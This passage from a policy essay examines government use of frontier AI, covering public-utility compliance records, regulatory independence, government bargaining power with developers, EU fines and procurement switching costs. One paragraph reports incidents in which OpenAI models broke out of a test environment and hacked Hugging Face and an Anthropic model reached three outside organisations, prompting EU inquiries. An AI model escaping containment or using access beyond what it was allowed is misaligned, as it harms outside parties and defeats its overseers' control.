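| Water utility's health violations | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations | 29 per cent more | Yes |
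| Power plant or hospital received any punishment after a violation | 1 per cent less likely | No |
| Power plant or hospital received a fine | 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Water utility faced formal enforcement after a violation | 3 per cent less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air pollution rules in a given year, so a 9 per cent increase means roughly one more facility in every hundred breaking them.

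Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing the incentives that public and private operators have to obey. Suppose two power plants need the same new filter. The private owner can usually pass the cost on to customers, but the manager of the public plant must ask politicians for the money, and they may not want to raise bills before an election. The public plant also has less to fear from breaking the rules. A regulator can threaten to close a private company, but not a city's only water supply, and a fine on a public body comes out of the budget that serves the public. Public managers also have allies in the legislature who can overturn a penalty. Regulators know all this, and may sympathise with fellow public servants, so they have less reason to start a case they could lose.

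The data fit this account but do not prove it, because they record violations and penalties, not motives. The strongest support comes from the water utilities, where the gap between public and private operators was widest for failures to take samples or send in reports. Those failures are mostly the managers' fault, whereas a dirty river is partly bad luck. However, the difference in compliance under the Clean Air Act was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro extended the comparison to all types of large facility. Public operators may also take on harder cases that private firms avoid, which statistical controls only partly capture. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he suggested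 giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is the classic example of a public operator that resisted regulation. It wanted to finish the Tellico Dam despite two federal environmental laws, and lost a series of administrative and court battles. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly completed dam because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. The Authority's supporters in Congress then obtained an exemption, and it finished the dam. It also resisted clean air and clean water rules at its other sites, according to a 1985 study by Robert Durant that Konisky and Teodoro discuss. Durant still thought government could learn to regulate itself. In 1977, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had been more pessimistic, suggesting that large public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

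### What changes when the supplier is private

Konisky and Teodoro studied regulators who policed public operators. With government-hosted AI, the most important safety rules, such as those on testing a model before release, bind a private developer, and the public operator is its customer. The 20 per cent gap in fines therefore does not imply that governments will fine OpenAI 20 per cent less often.

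Much of this mechanism is missing when a government licenses a model from a private developer. The developer raises money from investors and paying users and does not need a council's approval to hire more safety testers. If it breaks the law, customers can move to a competitor. But a regulator may still hesitate to act against a company when citizens depend on its product. If a tax authority's helpline runs on Claude, an order suspending Claude in the week before tax returns are due would also shut the helpline. The tax authority would then have a strong reason to ask ministers for a delay. The Tennessee Valley Authority lobbied Congress on its own behalf, and a tax authority might lobby just as hard for its supplier.

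Nobody has measured how often this happens. A fair test would compare how regulators treat developers that supply public services with how they treat similar developers that do not, but there are still too few frontier developers and enforcement cases to make this comparison. Meanwhile, a government can find out whether it has the problem by asking who would object if its regulator suspended the model tomorrow.

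The study applies more directly to the state's own duties as an operator, such as protecting claimants' data or letting them appeal to a human. Regulators and lawmakers already treat public bodies more leniently on such duties, as a matter of open policy. In 2022, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced that it would usually reprimand public bodies and fine them only in serious cases, because fines take money from public services. Two years later it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce. It said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy. The EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far it can fine its own public authorities, and caps fines on EU institutions at €1.5 million, while a company can face €35 million or more for the same offence.

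The reasoning is sensible, since a claimant whose data leaked gains nothing if the benefits office also loses part of its budget. But the regulator then needs other ways to make a public operator comply. It could order the office to stop using the agent until it fixes the fault, or publish the violation and name the official responsible.

### Keeping operator, promoter and regulator apart

The record of public utilities is compatible with governments running AI services, but it is a reason to keep the ministry that runs the service, and the one that seeks investment from AI companies, out of decisions about enforcing safety rules, as the United States learned from nuclear power.

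In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to license reactors and keep them safe. The Commission also ran its own laboratories and built nuclear weapons. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both sides. The weakness of this arrangement became public in hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling, the system that floods an overheating reactor with water. Engineers testified that they doubted the safety calculations of the Commission, which funded their laboratories and wanted more reactors built.

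Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons. The NRC inherited the old commission's staff and rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced how the NRC regulated.

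Separation made more difference in a later case, which also involved the Tennessee Valley Authority. In 1985 the Authority shut down all its working reactors because of safety and management problems. It could not restart them until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied, and the first did not return to service until 1988. This contrasts sharply with the Tellico Dam, although the Authority had less reason to resist because it had also lost confidence in its own reactors. Congress's reform left most of the government's weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority, however, and the department that ran them continued to supervise itself. Konisky and Teodoro describe the remaining clean-up from such past government activities as immense.

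Britain's arrangements for AI resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's after 1961. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology contains the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK Chat, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The department also promotes investment in AI, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate teams do these jobs, but they answer to the same minister. If the institute found a serious weakness in Claude, that minister would have to consider the safety warning alongside a public service and the partnership with Anthropic.

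The conflict has limited consequences at present because the institute is not a regulator and cannot block a model. Britain relies on existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, to apply the law in their own areas. Parliament may one day give the institute power to stop a release. Moving the institute out of the department first would be wise, because ministers will find the move harder once the institute starts making decisions they dislike.

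American practice in 2026 has been less orderly. When Amazon discovered the flaw that led to the June withdrawal, it took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, Bessent was already close to the rollout of one of the models because large American banks planned to use it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that every sport has to "separate the referee from the team players". Leahy was arguing against letting companies regulate themselves, but a government that runs its own AI services has a similar conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for a technically capable agency that would assess the strongest models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. If the government is also a customer, regular inspections would have the added benefit that the regulator would not have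 to reach its verdict just as a ministry was waiting to launch a service on the new model.

Splitting the roles makes staffing harder, because few officials understand frontier models well and each new agency needs some of them. Britain benefits from having people who run an AI service in the same department as people whose job is to attack models. A government that splits the roles can keep most of that benefit if the two agencies share information but the regulator alone makes enforcement decisions. The benefits office could send the regulator every serious error its agent makes, and the regulator could warn the office about new attacks. If the office wanted a penalty or a suspension delayed, it would have to ask in writing, and the regulator would publish the request with its answer. The head of the regulator would serve a fixed term, so that a minister could not replace them because a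 supplier was unhappy.

In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and, since August 2026, has been able to seek fines. It belongs to the same directorate that promotes European AI and helps pay for supercomputers that AI companies can use. The Commission also runs a chatbot for its own staff, GPT@EC, which makes it an operator, promoter and regulator at once. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that the Commission cannot overrule, supervises the Commission's own use of AI.

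The Supervisor has already shown that such independence can lead a public customer to obtain changes from one of the world's largest software companies. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law, partly because the contract did not say clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and why. It ordered the Commission to fix the problem or stop the data flows in question. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, so the public operator and its supplier were on the same side, much as the utility evidence would suggest. They also negotiated new terms, and in July 2025 the Supervisor closed the case, satisfied that the Commission now complied. However, the new terms were in the contract for the EU's own institutions, so a company or school that used the same software had to negotiate for itself.

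## How much bargaining power a government customer has

Unlike the European Commission in the Microsoft case, most public buyers have no independent supervisor to back them and must rely on the threat to take their business elsewhere. For that threat to work, the change the state demands must cost the developer less than losing the state as a customer, or the developer will let the state go. The change must also be worth more to the state than the loss from using the next-best model plus the switching cost, which is whatever the state must spend or lose to move. Otherwise, the developer can expect the state to stay, even if its officials threaten to leave.

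Suppose the benefits office wants its developer to keep complete records of the agent's actions for two years (the figures here are illustrative). This would cost the developer $1 million a year, less than it earns from the contract, so the first condition holds. The office values the records at $3 million a year. A rival developer already keeps such records, but its model makes more mistakes, which would cost the office $1 million a year. Switching would cost another $12 million, or $4 million a year over a three-year contract. The office would lose $5 million a year to gain $3 million, and the developer can work this out, so a threat to leave would not be believable. If the rival's model were already set up as a fallback, switching might cost only $1 million a year. The office would then lose $2 million a year to gain $3 million, and the threat would be believable.

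The example assumes that a rival already offers what the office wants, but for many safety demands no rival does. If every frontier developer tests its models for a month before release and a state wants three months, the state gains nothing by switching developers. It could only give up frontier models altogether, or leave at a loss so that suppliers believe its next threat. A further difficulty is that general changes protect people everywhere, while the state that threatens to leave bears all the losses from leaving. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so ministers who count only the benefit to their own citizens will undervalue a change that makes everyone safer.

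### What economists know about buyer power

The two conditions are a simplified version of standard bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash compared what each side gets from a deal with what it would get without one. Under Nash's assumptions, two sides that can pay each other money split the gain equally. The records cost the developer $1 million a year and are worth $3 million a year to the office, so the gain is $2 million. To split it equally, the office would pay the developer $2 million a year. The office can get this change without making a threat, though a believable threat would let it pay less.

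An alternative helps a negotiator only if it is good enough. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money, and one of them could walk away with a fixed amount. The fixed amount made little difference unless it was more than that person could expect from bargaining. An outdated open-weight model on a spare server may be a sensible precaution, but it will not get a ministry better terms.

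How good the next-best model is depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test of Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. An agency that uses AI to find security flaws in its own systems would lose a great deal by switching to Kimi, while an office that wants letters summarised might lose almost nothing.

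Size helps a buyer less than people tend to assume. Sara Ellison and Christopher Snyder studied American wholesale prices for antibiotics in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (2010). Large pharmacy chains got a modest discount on antibiotics that competing firms made, and no discount on those with a single maker. Hospitals got considerably better prices. A hospital can restrict its doctors to a list of approved drugs and leave a manufacturer off it, while a pharmacy has to stock what doctors prescribe. A small ministry may therefore get more from a developer than a large one if only the small one can switch.

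A state can also make its threat believable by giving up its freedom to back down, a tactic Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a law forbids ministries from buying any model that no outsider has tested, the official negotiating the contract cannot waive the requirement. The developer may still refuse, and the ministry would then lose its service.

### The sums for one developer

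Anthropic is a useful example because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its total for 2026 will probably be nearer $50 billion, because it took in only $16.3 billion in the first six months (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*).

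Suppose, for illustration, that a government pays Anthropic $130 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of an annual revenue of $68 billion. The government demands a general change, such as longer testing that delays every new model, which would cost the company 1 per cent of its revenue. That is $680 million a year, more than five times the value of the contract, so Anthropic would lose less money by giving up the customer. But the contract could easily justify a local change that costs $5 million, such as an extra filter on the government's copy.

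Even $130 million overstates the loss, because a developer that loses a customer no longer pays to serve it. Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for share-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15 per cent in the third quarter. If all its costs fell in proportion, losing the contract would reduce its profit by about $20 million. Training costs would not fall, so the actual loss would be between $20 million and $130 million. The company was also short of computing power and was renting some at high short-term prices, so it could have used the freed capacity immediately.

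Anthropic could afford a change that costs 1 per cent of its revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The illustrative safety change would cost $170 million a quarter. Anthropic gave up the larger sum when rivals were cutting prices and customers could move to them. If as many customers cared about longer testing as care about price, developers would probably offer it without any government asking.

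### Governments' share of revenue

The clearest figures on Anthropic's revenue from governments come from its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Its head of public sector told the court in March 2026 that the company expected more than half a billion dollars a year from public customers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Existing and expected Defense Department contracts accounted for more than $150 million of annual revenue. Half a billion dollars was about 2.7 per cent of revenue at the company's first-quarter pace of roughly $19 billion a year, but only about 0.7 per cent by the third quarter because private sales had grown. Anthropic expected public business to reach several billion dollars within five years, so the share may recover.

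Official contract records give a rough upper limit for the United States, the largest government buyer. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.9 billion a year. Even if one developer had received all of that annual sum, it would be only about 4 per cent of $68 billion, and many firms, including consultancies, shared the money. The contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, 98.9 per cent of it in the Defense Department, but agencies may never commit that much.

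The records also omit some of the most relevant deals. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI up to $200 million each over two years, as The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reported. Jack Poulson, who tracks military technology contracts, points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic awards used a type of agreement exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website. Including these deals would make little difference, since each is worth at most $100 million a year, less than the illustrative contract.

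Governments have far more power over a company that depends on them for revenue. Palantir, which sells data software to armies and police forces, took about 53.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. A government's threat to stop buying would alarm Palantir's investors more than it would alarm a frontier developer's. But Palantir does not train frontier models, so pressure on it would mostly change the software around them.

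### When the Pentagon carried out its threat

An unusually public dispute in February 2026 shows how much pressure a very large government customer can put on a developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* covers the account the company gave investors. The Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions, though, which is the reverse of a safety demand.

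The second condition held. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The first condition failed because Anthropic preferred to lose the business. A forecast based only on its sales figures would have missed this, since the company also had to consider its principles, its staff and its reputation with other customers.

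The government then raised the cost of refusing well beyond the loss of its own contracts. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so military contractors had to certify that they did not use its models in Pentagon work. The design company Figma warned investors that selling to the government might become harder because its AI features for federal agencies run on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

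Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the label and the federal ban could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026. That estimate may have been too high, because the executives needed to prove serious harm and because revenue in the third quarter was more than three times that of the first. But a court temporarily blocked both measures, so nobody knows what their full effect would have been. Few other governments could attempt a similar penalty. Britain, for example, does not have thousands of military contractors whose choice of software matters to a Californian company.

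The case may have influenced Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that other developers saw the consequences of defiance and became more willing to cooperate. In June a presidential order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, yet OpenAI agreed within days. Tillipman's explanation is that suppliers argue about terms but rarely walk away, because the American government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls entry to federal business. They do argue effectively, since an earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days of access. Tillipman acknowledges that the developers also had another reason to agree, since a working voluntary scheme is their best argument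 against a compulsory one.

### Fines compared with contracts

A regulator can fine a developer without giving up the developer's services. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Assuming Anthropic's annual turnover is $68 billion, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

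| Sum | Amount | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Pentagon award, per year | Up to $100 million | 0.15% |
| Illustrative government contract, per year | $130 million | 0.2% |
| Defense Department revenue that Anthropic expected to lose, per year | Over $150 million | 0.2% |
| All public-sector revenue that Anthropic expected, per year | Over $500 million | 0.7% |
| Illustrative general change, per year | $680 million | 1% |
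| Largest EU fine | About $2 billion | 3% |

For a company growing this fast, the maximum fine depends heavily on the year it is imposed. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the penalty rules, ties the limit to turnover in the preceding financial year. The limit for a fine in 2026 would therefore depend on turnover in 2025, when Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical, the limit would be about $170 million, little more than the illustrative contract. For a fine in 2027, the limit would depend on 2026 turnover and could reach about $1.5 billion.

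The Commission must also keep any fine proportionate and hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer will multiply the likely fine by the chance of having to pay it. If the limit is $2 billion, a year of the change, at $680 million, is cheaper only if the developer expects at least a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine. After three years, the change would have cost more than the maximum fine.

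The power to order changes may therefore matter more than the fine. Officials can demand technical records, examine models, question staff and require a company to correct its failures, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). They can also restrict a model's sale. If Europe brings in even a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that market would cost nearly $7 billion a year. But the regulator faces something like the customer's second condition, because Europeans would lose the model too. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. A developer could reasonably conclude that a ban is unlikely.

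The first real test of these powers concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In the first requests under the Act, the Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. A customer can ask that too, but a developer does not risk 3 per cent of its turnover by misleading a customer.

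On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. As of 6 December, it had opened neither. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The law exempts research, and some lawyers think this covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU's largest penalties will not apply to failures during testing, which is when these two occurred.

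The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Several of them could spend years on a fine against a company with Anthropic's resources.

### What revenue leaves out

A state has other things that developers want, and some are worth more than a contract. Only a state can clear a company's staff and systems for secret work. That approval also lets the company sell to private contractors who handle government data. Anthropic told the court it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from customers that depend on the Defense Department. Approval is valuable enough that Palantir charges other software companies to obtain it through Palantir's systems, a scheme Anthropic joined in 2025.

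Official customers also make a young company look more respectable, though losing them seems to hurt it more than gaining them helps. The worried calls to Anthropic came after the government had publicly called it a security risk. A ministry that quietly let a contract lapse would probably not have prompted them.

Electricity and land may be the most valuable things a state can offer. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so if a government's faster permits or cheaper power cut that by 1 per cent, the company would save nearly $9 billion. But many governments will compete to attract data centres. The economist Raymond Vernon noticed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a host country's position improves once a foreign company has built something it cannot move, such as a mine. But a host that then imposes harsh new terms may deter other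 investors, so it is better to put safety terms in the original permit. If the developer will train models on the site, the permit could require it to admit safety inspectors. Any improvements resulting from the inspections would reach every customer, including those in other countries.

Records held by a state, such as court judgments and medical scans, can help developers train better models. The state has to bargain before it hands them over, because it cannot easily remove them from a trained model. It also must protect the people in those records and has no right to trade that protection away.

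Developers also want favourable laws. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each company, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending was about 0.03 per cent of its revenue, so it is a poor measure of how much the laws are worth to the company. A government could offer lighter paperwork to developers that accept outside testing. It should be careful about offering lighter enforcement, because it would give up its strongest means of pressure in return for a promise, and the regulator would become part of the sales negotiation.

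A benefits office cannot offer a developer permits, security clearances or new laws by itself. A planning authority grants the first, a security agency grants the second and a legislature makes the third, so only the centre of government can combine them into one offer. Even then, planning and procurement law may forbid officials from deciding a permit or a contract on unrelated grounds.

### Buying together

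Several states could combine their contracts, as Song and colleagues recommend. Six states with illustrative contracts of $130 million each would pay Anthropic $780 million a year, more than the $680 million cost of the change. If Anthropic saved half that revenue by no longer serving them, it would take eleven states for the lost contracts to cost it more than the change.

Pooling strengthens buyers only if losing them all at once would hurt the seller more than the separate losses combined. In *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999), Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder found that mergers between American cable companies would have weakened their position against the channels they bought. But if eleven governments left a frontier developer at once, that would probably frighten private customers and investors in a way that one departure would not, though nobody has tested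 this.

Keeping the group together is the harder problem. If the developer changes its safety practices for all customers, countries outside the group benefit too, so each state would prefer that others bear the cost of leaving. The developer can also try to break up the group by offering one member a discount or an early release. A member with high switching costs may give in first, and its partners know it may.

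The EU faced a similar problem when it bought Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Member states agreed to let the Commission negotiate for them, and those taking part in a purchase agreed not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturer. This stopped companies from playing one country off against another, and small countries got the same terms as large ones. But AstraZeneca still delivered far fewer doses than planned in early 2021, and the Commission sued. A joint AI contract would need the same ban on side deals, along with an agreement on who pays if the members have to leave.

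Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries share regional AI capability and also negotiate guarantees of access. Shared computing power and a jointly maintained open-weight model would reduce what each country would lose by leaving a developer. This would help most with the second condition, which a larger joint contract does not help meet.

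## Keeping the cost of changing supplier low

The benefits office in the earlier example could not credibly threaten to leave its supplier while switching would cost $12 million, but it could once a ready fallback had cut the cost to $1 million. An office largely determines its switching cost years before any dispute, when it decides how to build the service. American federal agencies faced this problem in the 1970s, when they ran payrolls and benefits on mainframes, which were large central computers, with programs that often worked on only one company's machines. Economists and auditors later measured how hard it was for agencies to change suppliers.

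### Evidence from federal mainframes

A customer that keeps buying from the same company may be trapped or may like the product. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, tried to separate these explanations using 559 federal purchases of general-purpose mainframes between 1972 and 1983. The sellers were Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Univac, the five largest makers. Greenstein used a statistical model with data on whose machine an office already had, how much it had spent and what kind of computer it wanted to predict which maker it would choose.

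Having a mainframe already in the office multiplied a maker's odds of winning the next order by about 17 (e^2.84, where 2.84 is the estimated coefficient). IBM was the exception, as only 56 per cent of federal offices that had IBM systems chose IBM again, compared with about 90 per cent of its private customers. Many people blamed Jack Brooks, a congressman who took a close interest in computer buying and allegedly held up orders for IBM machines.

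Greenstein found a technical explanation for much of the difference. In the 1960s IBM replaced its 1400 series with the 360, which could run the old programs only by inefficiently imitating the old machine. An office with a 1400 faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM, so it had less reason to stay. IBM's coefficient was 3.31 lower than its rivals', but having a 360 or its successor, the 370, added back 2.36. At offices with those machines, IBM's odds were between six and seven times higher than they would otherwise have been. At offices with only older IBM machines, IBM had no measurable advantage.

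This is good evidence that incompatibility affects which supplier wins, and the version Greenstein (1993) published in an economics journal reached the same conclusion. The evidence doesn't show how much of the 17-fold advantage came from switching costs, since satisfied customers also return, as Greenstein acknowledged.

The amount an office had spent with its supplier made no clear difference. One possible reason is that much of what ties an office to its supplier is the one-time work of installing an operating system and training staff. If AI services work the same way, a small pilot could create much of the dependence that officials expect only from a national service. The IBM result also suggests that a good time to try a rival is when a developer retires a model, because the office must retest its service anyway and trying a rival takes relatively little extra work.

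Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined six purchases in which agencies had changed computer supplier (GAO, 1980). The agencies had allowed $6.0 million for conversion when they compared bids, but the actual and expected costs came to $56.2 million. Running the old and new computers side by side accounted for $20 million of this, against an allowance of only $130,000.

The Department of Energy based its estimate of the cost of converting about 1,000 programs on 18 test programs, which were probably simpler and better documented than the rest. The full conversion cost nine times the estimate. The Veterans Administration expected its conversion to take 12 months, but it took about 26. New laws kept changing the benefits it paid, so programmers had to alter the old programs and then make the same changes to the converted ones.

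GAO concluded that agencies would have kept the existing supplier in two of the six cases if the estimates had been accurate. In another case, the new supplier was still cheaper after GAO added the cost of switching. In 1977, GAO had estimated that conversions cost the federal government about $450 million a year, and that agencies could avoid about 24 per cent of this.

Six cases may not be typical. Greenstein (1995) reviewed the federal studies in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors in the US* and concluded that lock-in had determined several well-documented purchases but that its wider importance was unclear. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) used data on more than half of large American computer users to study their later move from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. They rejected supplier lock-in as an explanation of how users made the move. Customers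 may leave a supplier for a sufficiently attractive new technology even when leaving is expensive.

Some agencies bought from a chosen supplier without inviting other bids. In *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (Greenstein, 1995), the value of the purchase, the extent of competition between suppliers, and long experience with the existing supplier all helped predict whether an agency did this. Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, identified operating systems and application software as the main sources of switching costs, and argued that buyers partly choose their own dependence through everyday decisions about programming and maintenance.

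### When a buyer should ignore switching costs

*Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) showed that a government should not always count switching costs when it compares bids, contrary to GAO's assumption. If a supplier knows that its customer will count the cost of leaving, it can add that cost to its price.

In the model, two companies sell identical computers. One can supply a computer at a cost of 1, and the other at 1.1. Every office wants one computer and values it at 2. In the worked example, half the offices already use the higher-cost supplier. An office's switching cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Everyone knows all these figures.

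Suppose a central purchasing body ignores switching costs and accepts the lowest bid. The cheaper company bids just under 1.1 and wins every order. Its existing customers pay 1.1, while the other offices pay 1.1 plus an average of 0.5 to switch. The average cost is 1.35, which leaves a net benefit of 0.65 per office.

Now suppose each office counts its switching cost in full. The cheaper company can charge its existing customers 1.1 plus their switching cost, or 1.6 on average. An office with the more expensive supplier stays if switching would cost more than 0.1, the difference between the two companies' costs. It then pays 1 plus its switching cost, the most its supplier can charge without losing it. If switching would cost less, the cheaper company wins by lowering its bid enough to cover the switch, and the office pays 1.1, including the cost of switching. The net benefit across all offices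 falls to 0.4475.

Counting 21.5 per cent of switching costs gives the best result. Suppliers can then add only about a fifth of the switching cost to their prices, but an office still avoids switching when it would cost more than about 0.47.

| Share of switching costs counted | Average cost to offices with the cheaper supplier | Average cost to offices with the dearer supplier | Net benefit per office |
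|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 21.5 per cent | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| All | 1.60 | 1.51 | 0.45 |

The best rule depends on *m*, the share of offices that start with the more expensive supplier. The net benefit is 0.9 − 0.5*m* if the government ignores switching costs and 0.4 + 0.095*m* if it counts them fully. Ignoring them is therefore better until *m* reaches about 84 per cent. Beyond that point, the government pays for so many moves that lower prices no longer make up for them.

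A ministry should not copy the 21.5 per cent figure, because the model leaves out too much. It treats competing products as identical, but a cheaper AI system may make more mistakes. It covers a single purchase, so it leaves out offices' incentive to reduce their switching costs and suppliers' incentive to raise them. It assumes that everyone knows these costs, whereas a real office might exaggerate them to keep a favourite supplier. It also omits harm to claimants if a switch goes badly, and the leverage over safety that an office loses if it cannot leave its supplier. A promise to ignore switching costs is believable only if someone other than the office picks the winner. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, had this role for mainframes.

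But the model shows how much a government gains by lowering switching costs. If they ranged from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, counting them fully would give a net benefit of 0.695. That is higher than the net benefit of ignoring them at their original level, and no central body would have to overrule the office's choice.

### Lock-in to the cloud

Many governments reach a licensed model through a cloud company, so changing supplier may mean leaving two companies. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses Anthropic's model on Amazon's cloud. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed cloud provider each year. It attributed this to fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds and staff skills that did not transfer. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for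 basic computing and storage, and the regulator found that AI had not yet changed competition between cloud providers much.

A low switching rate, like repeat mainframe purchases, is ambiguous because satisfied customers stay too. The CMA had other evidence, including customers' accounts of the barriers to switching and years of unusually high returns at both companies, so its conclusion that many customers are locked in is persuasive.

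In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted voluntary changes instead of opening a formal cloud investigation. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop data-transfer fees for departing customers for at least 180 days, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime* (2026). By October they had done so and had linked their data centres directly to Google's, but the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*, 2026). The CMA also proposed stricter rules for Microsoft's business software and plans to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. It expects to decide by February 2027. In the European Union, the Data Act will end switching fees in 2027, according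 to Tech Policy Press.

Lower transfer fees will do little to help a service like GOV.UK Chat change supplier. Its 700,000 passages of guidance probably amount to a few gigabytes, which would cost less than a dollar to move at Amazon's usual rate of about nine cents a gigabyte. Technical differences between suppliers and the staff's skills are much bigger obstacles, and harder for a regulator to remove.

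### AI for a dollar

In August 2025 the GSA announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to Congress and the courts as well as agencies. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe the logic of such offers in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Companies compete to win customers early because they expect to have power over them later. This can be a fair bargain, since competition may force suppliers to give buyers much of the later profit in advance as a discount. An agency that pays $1 this year and somewhat too much for the next three may come out ahead.

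The bargain is worse for safety leverage, because the discount saves the agency money but does not make its threat to leave believable. The savings and the costs may also fall to different people, since the manager who launches a nearly free service gets credit for it and a successor negotiates the renewal.

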